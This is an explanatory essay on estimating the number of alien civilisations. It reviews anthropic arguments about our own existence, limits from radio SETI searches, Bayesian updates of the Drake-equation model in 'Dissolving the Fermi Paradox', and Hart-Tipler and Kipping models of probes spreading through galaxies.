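Suppose that the nine factors in the example all share a single value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. N is then below 1 if that value is below 0.06, which has a 30% chance of happening, instead of 25%. The expected number of civilisations also rises, from 100 to 5,120. When factors tend to be high or low together, very low and very high values of N become more common. When a high value for one factor tends to go with a low value for another, N varies less and the chance of being alone usually falls.

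Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that two physical causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising many planets at once, had modest effects. In their main model, correlations between factors other than the abiogenesis rate could not matter very much, because that rate is far more uncertain than the rest. It has a standard deviation of 50, while L, the most uncertain of the other factors, has a range of eight orders of magnitude.

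### Ignorance and rarity

A more basic objection is that the method treats ignorance as evidence that life is rare. A fraction cannot be greater than 1, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero. The less we know about fl, the lower its range extends, and the more likely it seems that we are alone.

The model limits this effect because it puts the uncertainty into the rate of abiogenesis, which can be very high as well as very low. However wide the distribution, the chance that N is below 1 would never exceed about 55%. Sandberg also stresses that he and his colleagues do not claim that life is rare, only that present knowledge does not rule it out.

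The objection is stronger if life could begin in several ways. Suppose there are ten possible chemical routes to life, and each has an even chance of being practically impossible. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are impossible is one in 1,024. The overall rate depends mainly on the fastest route, so discovering more possible routes should make very low rates less likely. A single distribution for the overall rate can easily hide this. But the routes may share an obstacle. For instance, proteins and nucleic acids tend to break up in water, which could block many routes at once.

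Part of the paper's argument holds whatever distribution we choose. With its ranges for the other factors, N can be at most a trillion times fl. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that life arises on fewer than one suitable planet in a trillion must therefore accept at least a 10% chance that N is below 1. The same reasoning applies to fi and fc.

Lumina calculated how much a second origin of life would change the chance that N is below 1. It assumed that we had found life on Saturn's moon Titan, and also raised ne to allow for habitable moons. The chance fell from 48% to 7%.

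## What our own existence implies

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives a 38% chance that N is so low that we should not expect even one civilisation in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek argue that humanity's existence rules out most of those low values and so sets a lower limit on N. Whether they are right depends on how much a species can learn about how common life is from the fact that life arose on its own planet.

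### Carter's argument

Carter argued in 1983 that it can learn nothing. Suppose for simplicity that abiogenesis is either easy, so that it happens on most suitable planets, or hard. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is easy, given that we observe life on our own planet, is

P(easy | life) = P(life | easy) × P(easy) / [P(life | easy) × P(easy) + P(life | hard) × P(hard)]

P(easy) and P(hard) are the priors, which add up to 1. P(life | easy) and P(life | hard) are the probabilities of observing life on Earth if abiogenesis is easy and if it is hard. Any species that examines its home planet will find life there, so Carter set both to 1. The formula then reduces to P(easy | life) = P(easy). Someone who began with a 30% probability that abiogenesis is easy should still assign it 30% after observing life on Earth.

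Balbi and Lingam compare our position to that of a sleeper beside an urn of red and white balls. Somebody draws balls one at a time and wakes the sleeper at the first white one. The sleeper is bound to see a white ball if the urn contains any, so seeing one doesn't indicate how common they are. The observation is even less informative if the urn is larger, because one white ball in a million would be enough to wake the sleeper.

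### Whitmire's reply

Most later authors accepted this argument, but Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, objected that it mishandles evidence we already have. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once we know a fact, its probability is 1 whichever theory is true, so it seems that no known fact could support a theory. But when Einstein published general relativity, physicists counted it as strong support that the theory explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for some 50 years.

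Glymour's remedy was to ask how probable the evidence was before anyone had it. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in a row. The chance of this beforehand was 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin with two heads. If the two kinds of coin were equally likely at the start, the probability that this one is fair is now (1/8) / (1/8 + 1) = 1/9. Whitmire wants to treat life on Earth the same way, by asking how likely it was before it began.

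The 2022 paper concluded that abiogenesis cannot be extremely rare, but it had assumed much of this by giving easy abiogenesis a prior close to 1. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) corrects the mistake. It applies Carter's reasoning about unrelated timescales to the time life typically takes to start and the time a planet stays habitable, which are unlikely to be about equal. (Whitmire gives the example of radioactive half-lives, of which only 38 of some 3,000 are within a factor of ten of one year.) Life was almost certain to arise on the Earth if it typically starts much sooner than planets become uninhabitable, but had less than a one in ten chance if it typically takes much longer. The fact that life did arise here therefore favours easy abiogenesis by more than 10 to 1, and someone who began with even odds should now be at least about 91% sure of it.

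Whitmire is right about old evidence, but Carter's argument doesn't depend on the evidence being old. Suppose a billion people each toss the same kind of coin three times, and only those who get three heads may speak. A person who gets three heads learns something about the coins, because she would have seen any other result. A listener who hears only that somebody got three heads learns nothing about them, because somebody would have done so with either kind of coin. Whitmire treats the Earth as a planet picked out in advance, like the person tossing, whereas Carter puts us in the listener's position because nobody was on the Earth beforehand to pick it out.

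In *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, Epstein (2016) argues that we should judge a chance process using only evidence we could have described before seeing the outcome. The paper is about whether the laws of physics are evidence for other universes, but the rule also bears on what our existence implies about life. Before there was any life, nobody could have described the Earth as "our planet". By Epstein's rule, the evidence is arguably that life arose somewhere, which is much weaker than its having arisen here.

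Whitmire also compares the origin of life with his own conception. Suppose his parents had an 85% chance per year of conceiving without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and were initially as likely to use it as not. His existence then makes it 99% likely that they used none. This is correct, but there are many couples of both kinds, and most children come from those who don't use contraception. The rate of abiogenesis, by contrast, is a single unknown value that Whitmire takes to be the same for all Earth-like planets. The 2025 paper therefore asks instead whether conception is easy for humans in general. That comparison is closer, but someone who sides with Carter will again reject the answer because whoever asks the question has already been conceived.

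Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life*, defends the selection effect without discussing Whitmire, but one of his objections applies to Whitmire's argument. If we may infer that life is common because the Earth has it, we may infer the same about shoelaces. With even odds at the start, Whitmire's formula would make it at least 91% likely that Earth-like planets usually produce shoelaces. Whitmire could answer that nobody should start with even odds on shoelaces, but the 91% for life depends just as much on the even odds he assumed for abiogenesis.

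If Whitmire's reasoning were sound, it would prove much more than he claims. Suppose "hard" abiogenesis means that life arises on one suitable planet in a trillion. The existence of life on Earth would then favour easy abiogenesis by a trillion to one, and hardly any argument from chemistry could outweigh that.

### A lower limit from one civilisation

Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's argument but apply it to a weaker piece of evidence, which is that the observable universe contains at least one civilisation. Let n be the expected number of civilisations existing there now. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), and they look for the value of n at which this chance is only 5%:

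1 − e^(−n) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.051

Our own existence excludes values of N below about 0.05 for the observable universe, at 95% confidence. The Galaxy has 3 × 10^11 of the universe's 2 × 10^22 stars, and multiplying by that share gives a lower limit on N for the Galaxy of about 8 × 10^-13.

They treat Frank and Sullivan's lower threshold for the biotechnical probability, 2.5 × 10^-24, in the same way. At that value, the chance of any civilisation ever arising is only 1%, so they call it a lower limit at 99% confidence. Frank and Sullivan did not describe it that way.

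The limit at 95% confidence means that if n were below 0.051, the chance of our existing would have been less than 5%. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that n is above 0.051. Someone with strong chemical reasons for believing that n is 0.04 would have to accept that the chance of our existing was only 4%, which isn't absurd.

The limit also does little by itself to make other civilisations likely. If at least one exists, the chance of two or more was 42% for an n of 1. For any n, it is

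[1 − (1 + n)e^(−n)] / [1 − e^(−n)]

If there is at least one civilisation, the probability that there are others is 2.5% when n, the expected number, is 0.051, 23% when n is 0.5, 42% when n is 1, 69% when n is 2 and 93% when n is 4. Baak and Snoek emphasise the 42% because they regard 1 as the natural estimate of n for someone who has seen one civilisation. But we know only that there is *at least* one, and the probability of that keeps rising as n increases. The best-fitting value is 1 only if there is *exactly* one, which is the point in dispute.

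### The effect on the 2018 model

Baak and Snoek then apply their limit to the distribution from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They draw values of N from it and discard those below the limit, about 24 of every 100. In their version of the model, 48 of every 100 draws had N below 1 before the cut. Afterwards, 24 of the remaining 76 do, or 32%. For the observable universe, 26 of every 100 draws had n below 1, and only about two of those remain after the cut.

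| Treatment of our existence | N below 1 in the Galaxy | n below 1 in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | 48% | 26% |
| Values below the limit removed | 32% | 2.4% |
| Every value reweighted | about 30% | about 0.7% |

The last row approximates what Bayes' rule would give. Removing everything below a limit treats an n of 0.050 as impossible and an n of 0.052 as no less likely than before, although our existence is almost equally surprising in both cases. Bayes' rule instead multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − e^(−n). An n of 0.01 then keeps 1% of its weight instead of none, and an n of 0.1 keeps less than 10% instead of all of it. The second change matters more here because the distribution is wide and the cutoff left values between 0.051 and 1 unchanged. The cutoff therefore slightly overstates the probability that we are alone.

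The choice of prior matters less once the values below the limit are removed. With the original, wider distribution for the rate of abiogenesis, removing them would leave about a one in four chance that N is below 1 and less than a 2% chance that n is below 1. A wider distribution puts more of its low values far below the limit and fewer just above it.

### Habitable planets in the Milky Way

Balbi and Lingam had used the same kind of evidence in 2023 to look for a lower limit on fl, the chance of abiogenesis. They supposed that life could start on M planets in the Galaxy and required that it had started on at least one, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − fl)^M. Using three priors with a minimum of 10^-15, they calculated the value that fl exceeds with 95% probability.

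An optimist, who treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, starts with a lower limit of about 5% and ends with almost the same one unless the Galaxy has very few habitable planets. A pessimist, whose prior strongly favours low values, starts at the floor and stays within about a factor of five of it. Only an agnostic, who gives every order of magnitude equal weight, learns much. The agnostic's limit rises from 5 × 10^-15 to 0.015 if the Galaxy has ten habitable planets, to 0.00006 if it has 10,000 and to 10^-7 if it has ten million.

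More habitable planets therefore mean a weaker lower limit on the chance that life starts on any one of them, contrary to the common argument that life must be widespread because there are so many planets. If life started on one of only ten planets, the chance is probably not tiny, but one success among ten million planets is compatible with a very low one. Balbi and Lingam point out that in a "Rare Earth" galaxy, with very few truly habitable planets, life would for this reason start easily on them.

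For the agnostic, the limit multiplied by the number of planets is always about 1, so the calculation adds little to its starting assumption that the Galaxy has at least one inhabited planet. By itself, it barely constrains fl.

### Which region has to contain a civilisation?

Balbi and Lingam require one success in the Milky Way, Baak and Snoek one in the observable universe, and Whitmire, in effect, one on the Earth. The result depends on which region is chosen. The table applies the same 5% test to the biotechnical probability in each case. It counts any civilisation that has ever arisen and uses Frank and Sullivan's average of 0.2 suitable planets per star.

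| Region that must have produced a civilisation | Suitable planets | Lower limit on the biotechnical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Earth | 1 | 0.05 |
| The Milky Way | 6 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^-13 |
| The observable universe | 4 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^-23 |
| A universe with 10^100 stars | 2 × 10^99 | 3 × 10^-101 |

The first row would imply that at least three billion civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way over its history. Baak and Snoek avoid this conclusion by using all the stars in the observable universe, which they say gives the most general and pessimistic limit. But that region has no special status either. An astronomer beyond its edge would be at the centre of a different observable universe and could make the same calculation.

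The universe probably extends far beyond that edge. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that space appears to be flat or nearly flat, which suggests that the universe is very large or infinite. If it contains 10^100 stars, as Totani thinks likely, and at least one civilisation must exist somewhere in it, the lower limit on n falls from 0.051 to about 10^-79. In Baak and Snoek's version of the 2018 model, practically no draws are that low, so the chance that n is below 1 stays at 26%. In an infinite universe there is no lower limit, because any probability above zero produces civilisations somewhere.

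Baak and Snoek's arithmetic is correct, and they acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute its premise. Their limit holds if the observable universe is all there is. If it isn't, they need a reason to require a civilisation in this region. The fact that we live here is not enough, because it would equally justify requiring one on Earth.

### Three rules compared

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) describes the main rules philosophers have proposed for reasoning from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we reason as if we were a random member of the observers who actually exist, and our existence shows only that there is at least one observer like us. When all civilisations are alike, this is Baak and Snoek's requirement without the restriction to the observable universe. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we multiply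 the probability of each possible world by the number of observers like us it contains. Carter's rule is simpler than both, since it takes our existence as given and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Whitmire mentions the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses that predict more observers, as a further argument for easy abiogenesis, but calls it controversial. His main calculation already has the same effect. If Earth is a typical suitable planet, a hypothesis that makes life on Earth a thousand times more likely also predicts a thousand times as many inhabited planets.

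Suppose the whole universe has 1,000 suitable planets. Civilisations are either common, with a chance of one in ten on each planet, or rare, with a chance of one in 10,000, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. If civilisations are common, the expected number is 100 and the chance of at least one is practically 100%; if they are rare, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. The table shows the probability that civilisations are rare under each rule, and repeats the calculation for a universe with a trillion suitable planets.

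| Rule | 1,000 planets | A trillion planets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take our existence as given | 50% | 50% |
| Require at least one civilisation | 8.7% | 50% |
| Weight by the number of observers | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the larger universe, civilisations would almost certainly exist even if they were rare, so requiring at least one to exist changes nothing and the answer is the same as Carter's. Weighting by observers gives odds of 1,000 to 1 whatever the size of the universe, because those odds depend only on the ratio between the two expected numbers.

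This weighting can overwhelm almost any prior. Finnveden deliberately began with a pessimistic one, in which the median rate of abiogenesis is one origin per 10^100 planets and there is only about a 2% chance that life typically starts at least once on each suitable planet. After weighting, that 2% possibility has nearly all the probability. Applying the same rule to the original 2018 ranges would lower the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to under 1%, before accounting for the fact that nobody has detected another civilisation.

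The result depends on who counts as an observer like us. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, count only those with the same information as us, who live in a young civilisation 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a region that no other civilisation has taken over. A commenter on Finnveden's post gave an example of how this can favour a theory with less life. If life is certain on Earth and absent elsewhere under one theory, and has a 50% chance on every planet under another, the self-indication assumption favours the first by two to one.

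Supporters of the self-indication assumption, which weights theories by how many observers they predict, argue that the more places there are for someone like you, the more likely it is that you would fill one. The assumption also cancels the Doomsday Argument, according to which humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be unusually early humans. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds several of the arguments for the assumption flawed or at best inconclusive. The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose two theories of cosmology fit the data equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. The assumption makes that theory a trillion times more probable than the other, so physicists would hardly need to do the experiment that could decide between them.

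Some philosophers separate what we should believe from how we should act. Under *anthropic decision theory*, which Finnveden favours, we update our beliefs only on the fact that at least one copy of us exists. But all our copies will make the same choice we do, so someone who cares about the total result should give more weight to worlds with more copies. Such a person acts as though civilisations were common while still believing they may well be rare.

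The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion, and we cannot settle which rule is right by observing our own planet. Starting from the same prior, the Center on Long-Term Risk report finds that, under the self-indication assumption, many expanding civilisations will almost certainly appear in the part of the universe we can still affect. Under one version of the self-sampling assumption, it finds about an 85% chance that none will.

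The rules differ much less about what finding a second civilisation would imply, since our existence did not require one. Suppose astronomers in the example examined one other planet, chosen at random, and found a civilisation there. This discovery would be 1,000 times as likely if civilisations are common as if they are rare. Under all three rules, the probability that they are rare would then be 0.1% or less.

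## What the absence of detections rules out

Nobody has found a second civilisation, which sets upper limits on N. These limits depend on what we would have noticed. Radio searches hardly restrict N, but the absence of alien settlers would restrict it enormously if we could be sure that civilisations spread between the stars.

### A thousand silent stars

Suppose that a fraction f of stars have a transmitter we could detect. The chance that n randomly chosen stars all lack one is (1 − f)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of f at which this chance is only 5%:

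f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If astronomers check 1,000 stars perfectly and find nothing, at most about 0.3% of stars have a transmitter. In a Galaxy of 300 billion stars, that still allows up to about 900 million stars with transmitters.

Real searches can miss transmitters, so *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) also divides the limit by the share of detectable signals that the software finds and the share of the time that a transmitter points at us. Margot's group used the 100-metre Green Bank telescope and captured emissions from 70,857 stars. Their software picked out about 100 million candidate signals, all of which turned out to be human-made. If transmitters are always on and pointed at us, fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light-years has a transmitter that this search could detect.

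To test the software, Margot's group added 10,000 artificial signals to the data and recovered 94% of them. They then simulated a widely used method that averages many successive measurements. Averaging smears out a signal whose frequency drifts as its planet moves, so the simulated method recovered 25% of signals drifting by 2 hertz per second and 6% of those drifting by about 9 hertz per second. For the fastest drifts, a survey using that method would set a limit 16 times weaker from the same stars.

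The share of time a transmitter spends pointing at us can matter far more. If each transmitter points our way for one hour a year, Margot's limit rises from one star in 16,000 to more than half of all stars.

### Power and frequency

Cooper (2026) reported in *Are aliens running out of places to hide?* that astronomers may already have scanned millions more stars than they thought. This matches a recount by Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025) in *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*. A telescope pointed at one star also receives signals from every star behind it. Earlier researchers had used a star catalogue to count 288,315 stars in the fields of a survey with 1,327 targets. Mason and colleagues used a computer model of the Galaxy to include stars too faint or distant for the catalogue, and got 6,182,364.

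Most of these stars are so far away that the survey could have detected only an extremely powerful transmitter. The table gives the recount for the survey's Green Bank observations. Power here means what a transmitter would need if it radiated equally in all directions. The Arecibo radar, the strongest ever built on Earth, reached about 2 × 10^13 watts by that measure. The last column applies the 3/n rule to 300 billion stars and assumes a perfect search for transmitters that are always on.

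| Transmitter power (watts) | Range (light-years) | Stars covered | Upper limit for the Galaxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 | 950 | 1,828 | 490 million |
| 10^15 | 3,000 | 36,071 | 25 million |
| 10^16 | 9,600 | 367,616 | 2.4 million |
| 10^17 | 30,000 | 3,091,788 | 290,000 |
| 10^18 | 82,000 | 5,115,832 | 180,000 |

So the recount greatly improves the limits on transmitters thousands of times stronger than Arecibo's, but not on those only a few times stronger. In the first row the older catalogue had more stars (2,599), because the model leaves out some nearby ones. Mason and colleagues also did not correct for smearing, which weakens signals that drift by more than 0.15 hertz per second. The Earth's rotation can cause about that much drift.

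Each limit holds only for the frequencies searched. Most radio searches have kept to frequencies between 1.42 and 1.66 gigahertz, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *NAM 2026* (2026). This range lies between the natural emissions of hydrogen and hydroxyl. In a conference abstract, Mason (2025) described the first search for transmitters with ALMA, an array in Chile that observes at much higher frequencies. It covered 28 stars near 91 and 93 gigahertz and found no transmitter above 7 × 10^17 watts. Even a perfect search of 28 stars that found nothing could not rule out a transmitter around one star in ten.

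Most searches also look for signals only a few hertz wide, because no natural source produces them. Human transmitters increasingly spread their power over a much wider band, which such searches would miss. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for these wider signals from stars within 326 light-years. Flares on active stars can look the same, so only 32,985 of the stars were useful for signals of moderate strength. Fewer than about one in 6,700 of these has a steady transmitter brighter than a billion watts per hertz. The Earth's combined leakage is only about 400 watts per hertz, so the search would have missed civilisations identical to ours even if every one of those stars had one.

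### Timing and the cosmic haystack

A civilisation could save energy by transmitting only now and then and aiming at one planet at a time. A survey that spends a few minutes on each star would probably miss it. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a search timed to a moment that both sides could work out without contact. From some stars, the Earth appears to cross the face of the Sun once a year. A civilisation there might transmit at the middle of the crossing, when its star is directly opposite the Sun in our sky. Two large earlier surveys probably spent about 0.0004% of their time on this point. Pilot observations on three nights in 2023 found nothing, and the full survey should take about four years. It could detect an Arecibo-strength signal from 32 to 79 light-years away.

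Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, combined such considerations into an eight-dimensional "cosmic haystack" of possible signals. They calculated that the fraction covered by large radio searches was about the volume of a hot tub or small swimming pool compared with that of the Earth's oceans. *Only a small fraction of space has been searched for aliens* (Grossman) gives the figures as 7,700 litres out of 1.335 billion trillion, or about 6 × 10^-18. The survey that Sheikh and colleagues plan would cover between 5 × 10^-21 and 3 × 10^-20 of the haystack.

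An earlier estimate, from 2010, shows how much such figures depend on the assumed lifetime of transmitters. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives its range as 5 × 10^-26, if transmitters last 100 years, to 1.5 × 10^-18, if they last 3 billion years.

These tiny fractions don't measure how likely the searches were to succeed. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the calculation counts every part of the haystack equally, though much of it may have almost no chance of containing a signal. Wright, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Into the Cosmic Haystack* (2018), also warned against concluding that a search is hopeless. Searchers need to cover the whole haystack only to prove that it has no needles, and if there are many, they could find one early.

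The haystack estimate and the star counts are therefore compatible. Astronomers have searched millions of stars for continuous, extremely powerful narrowband signals at a few favoured frequencies, but very few stars for most other kinds of signal. Turning a limit on transmitters of these powerful signals into a limit on N requires an assumption about what fraction of civilisations build them.

### Fewer than 210 civilisations

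Solomonides and Terzian (2016), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox*, got a much lower limit by considering how far broadcasts have travelled. They treated the Galaxy as a flat disc with a radius of 32,620 light-years. Each civilisation sits at the centre of a smaller disc of broadcasts, whose radius grows by one light-year a year. If N civilisations have broadcast for H years on average, their discs cover this share of the Galaxy, ignoring overlaps:

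N × H² / 32,620²

N here is the number of civilisations that have ever existed in the Galaxy. Solomonides and Terzian assumed that our place in the Galaxy is typical, so we should expect to hear from somebody once the share reaches one half. We have heard nothing, so N should be below 32,620² / (2H²).

To estimate H, they again assumed that we are typical. Humans had been broadcasting strongly for about 80 years. If that is at least 5% of the average, H is at most 1,600 years. The formula then gives 208, which is why the stated limit is "fewer than 210".

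But 1,600 years was their highest value for H, and the higher H is, the fewer civilisations the limit allows. An H of 80 years would allow about 83,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Solomonides and Terzian combine 80 years with the figure of 210 to show that broadcasts have reached only about 0.1% of the Galaxy. From this they conclude that it is unsurprising we have heard nothing and that we might expect to hear something in about 1,500 years.

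The 50% criterion is also weak. If broadcasts have reached half the Galaxy, a typical planet still has an even chance of having received none. A 95% limit that allows for overlaps would be about 1,250 civilisations instead of 208, even with an H of 1,600 years. We also may not be able to detect a broadcast that reaches us. The paper acknowledges that signals weaken with the square of the distance, but its formula leaves this out. Ordinary leakage like ours would be far too faint at 1,600 light-years, so 210 is not a reliable upper limit.

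### Four ways to update the 2018 model

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use Bayes' rule to update their whole distribution for N given the absence of detections. They do this separately for four observations.

In the first case, astronomers have checked 1,000 random stars and found no civilisation. If the galaxy has N civilisations among its 300 billion stars, the chance of this result is (1 − N/300 billion)^1,000, which is still 97% when N is 10 million. The result therefore makes only the very highest values of N much less likely.

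The second is that there is no civilisation within 18 parsecs (59 light-years), the distance from which our own typical radio emissions might be detectable. If V is the volume of the Galaxy, the chance of finding none within a distance d is

e^(−4πNd³/(3V))

The preprint instead prints 1 minus this expression, which is the chance of finding *at least one*. If the expected number within d is 3, the chance of finding none is 5%, but the printed formula gives 95%. The mistake seems to be confined to the printed formula, because the update lowered the mean of N from 27 million to 78,000, and the printed version would have given more weight to high values.

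The third observation comes from a survey of 100,000 galaxies, none of which seemed to contain a civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. The calculation assumes a 50% chance that such energy use is technologically possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilisation achieves it. With even one civilisation per galaxy, the survey should then have found about 1,000 cases if the technology is possible, and none if it isn't. Finding none therefore roughly halves the weight on every N above 1. Before the update, these values had 48% of the probability and lower values had 52%. Halving the 48 leaves 24, so the lower values now have 52 out of 76, or 68%. The published figure is 66%, because some values below 1 lose probability too.

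The last observation is that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy. Civilisations appear at a rate of N/L per year. If one appears every million years and settling the Galaxy takes 10 million years, about 10,000 appeared early enough to have reached us by now. If all of them spread, at least one would almost certainly have reached us. The absence of settlers is unsurprising only if no more than a few civilisations have appeared in the Galaxy's whole history.

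| Observation | Mean N | N below 1 | N below 10^-10 | Median fl | Median L (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None used | 27 million | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| Nothing among 1,000 stars | 2.5 million | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| Nothing within 59 light-years | 78,000 | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^-6 | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide energy use | 19 million | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
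| No settlement | 0.07 | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1 million |

The first two updates add between one and five percentage points to the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Searches of nearby stars can add no more than that here, so someone who doubts that civilisations spread or capture the light of whole galaxies should keep their estimate fairly close to the original 52%.

The settlement update depends on its assumptions. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord distinguish between individual failures, such as one civilisation choosing not to travel, and systematic ones, such as interstellar travel being impossible. Individual failures matter little when there are many civilisations. If only one in 1,000 of the 10,000 civilisations in the example spread, there would still be about ten on average, and the chance of none would be less than one in 20,000. A systematic failure affects all of them at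 once. If there is a 10% chance that settlement is impossible or that we could not recognise it, the 99.6% figure falls to about 90%. With a 50% chance, it falls to about 67%. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that their conclusions survive unless we consider systematic failure very likely. This is true of their general result but not of the 99.6% figure.

### Why the update falls on fl

In this model, the absence of detections is very weak evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves, though some people take it as a warning that they do. It lowers the median of fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but never lowers the median of L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, by much more than half.

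A simplified example shows why. Suppose one suitable planet forms each year and life always leads to a civilisation. Suppose also that fl is either 1 or practically zero and L is either 1,000 or a billion years, with all four combinations equally likely. If fl is 1, N is 1,000 or a billion, depending on L.

A weak observation might rule out only the combination that gives an N of a billion. Of the three that remain, two have an fl near zero and two have the short L, so a low fl and a short L each become somewhat more likely. A strong observation that rules out any N above 1 removes both combinations in which life is common. Life must then be rare, and L is again equally likely to be short or long. The table has the same pattern, as the median of L falls most after finding nothing within 59 light-years and returns to a million years when the observation is the lack of settlement.

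The falls in the median of fl exaggerate the strength of the evidence, though. In the third row, the median falls by a factor of about 200,000, yet the chance that N is below 1 rises by only five percentage points. The original distribution puts almost no probability between common life and extremely rare life, so removing a few percent from the top moves the median a long way down.

The conclusion also depends on the past factors being far more uncertain than the later ones. According to the paper, the conclusion can fail if the uncertainty about the past factors shrinks to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if fc proves extremely uncertain. A second origin of life in the Solar System would remove much of the uncertainty about fl. If biologists also found that life usually leads to intelligence, the absence of detections would become much stronger evidence that civilisations are short-lived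 or hard to detect.

### The Hart-Tipler argument

In 1980, Frank Tipler strengthened Michael Hart's 1975 version of the Fermi paradox by replacing settlers with von Neumann probes, machines that travel to another star and build copies of themselves from local material. One civilisation would need to launch only one successful probe, whose descendants would cross the Galaxy in an estimated 300,000 to 20 million years (Williams, 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*). That is a tiny part of the Galaxy's age, yet we see no probes. Hart and Tipler concluded that nobody has ever launched one and that no other civilisation has existed in the Galaxy.

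Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They thought settlement would be much slower and more haphazard than Hart and Tipler had calculated, and they questioned whether civilisations would want to expand without limit or whether their colonies would last for millions of years. They also suggested that travellers might have avoided the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here, or that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down other civilisations' probes.

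Later work weakened some of these replies. Duncan Forgan found in 2019 that predatory machines would generally not reduce the number of probes much. Deliberate avoidance requires civilisations across the whole Galaxy to follow the same policy, which Forgan considered contrived given how long messages take to cross it. Slow and uneven settlement is a better objection. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis showed that if some colonies never send out further colonies, expansion can leave large regions empty, and the Earth may be in one of them. This explanation works better for living settlers, who may be choosy about planets, than for machines that can use almost any rock.

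The weakest step in the argument is the last one. If no probe has ever reached us, that shows at most that no civilisation launched probes that spread everywhere. Hart and Tipler must also assume that if other civilisations had existed, at least one would have launched such probes. That is plausible if there have been a million civilisations, but much less so if there have been five.

### Filling the universe

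If probes can cross a galaxy so quickly, they might also travel between galaxies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how much of the universe they would have filled by now. Kipping calls the process an "infection", which could consist of probes, settlers or something nobody has thought of. An infected galaxy stays infected and can no longer produce observers like us. The model has three parameters:

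- λ is the rate at which each galaxy starts an infection of its own.
- u is the speed at which infections spread.
- t_start is the time after the Big Bang when the first infections could begin.

A galaxy remains free of infection only if no infection has started there and none has arrived from elsewhere. The chance that none has started there is e^(−λT), where T is the time since t_start.

Infections from elsewhere take more work because the universe is expanding. Let a be the size of the universe at some moment relative to its size today. An infection that began at time t′ has by now reached galaxies at a present distance of

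χ = ∫ (u / a) dt, from t′ to today

Dividing by a allows for expansion. When the universe was half its present size, a light-year of travel covered what is now two light-years.

Any infection that began at t′ within the distance χ of us would have arrived by now. A sphere of that radius contains (4π/3)nχ³ galaxies, where n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and each of them starts infections at the rate λ. Adding up all the possible starting times gives the expected number of infections that would have reached us:

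X = (4π/3) n λ ∫ χ³ dt′, from t_start to today

The chance that none has done so is e^(−X), so the infected share of galaxies is

f = 1 − e^(−λT − X)

Newly infected galaxies send out infections too, but these travel at the same speed as the original one and can never overtake it, so they need no separate term.

In his main example, Kipping sets u to a tenth of the speed of light and t_start to 4.5 billion years, about the time the Earth took to produce a technological species. The earliest infections would by now have reached galaxies about 1.4 billion light-years from where they began. A sphere of that radius contains over three million galaxies. Half the universe is infected if one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10^17, has ever started an infection.

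Starting later makes little difference. The oldest known rocky planets formed about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Adding the Earth's age of 4.5 billion years gives a t_start of 7.3 billion years, and half the universe is then infected if one galaxy in 240,000 has started an infection. Speed matters much more because X grows with the cube of the speed u. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough to infect half the universe.

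As the number of starts rises, the universe also goes abruptly from mostly empty to mostly full. Infecting 99.9% of galaxies takes only ten times as many starts as infecting half of them. Kipping told Universe Today that he had expected cosmic expansion to isolate most galaxies and was surprised that it didn't, even when the infection spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

This gives an upper limit in the same way as an empty search. If the Milky Way is a random galaxy, it had only a 5% chance of escaping infection when X is 3. For expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, X reaches 3 when about one galaxy in 230,000 has produced a civilisation that spreads without stopping. That limit is far lower than any from radio searches, but it applies only to civilisations of this kind. If one civilisation in a million spreads this way, the same limit allows more than four civilisations per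 galaxy over the history of the universe. All of them could transmit, build cities or explore nearby stars without affecting the calculation.

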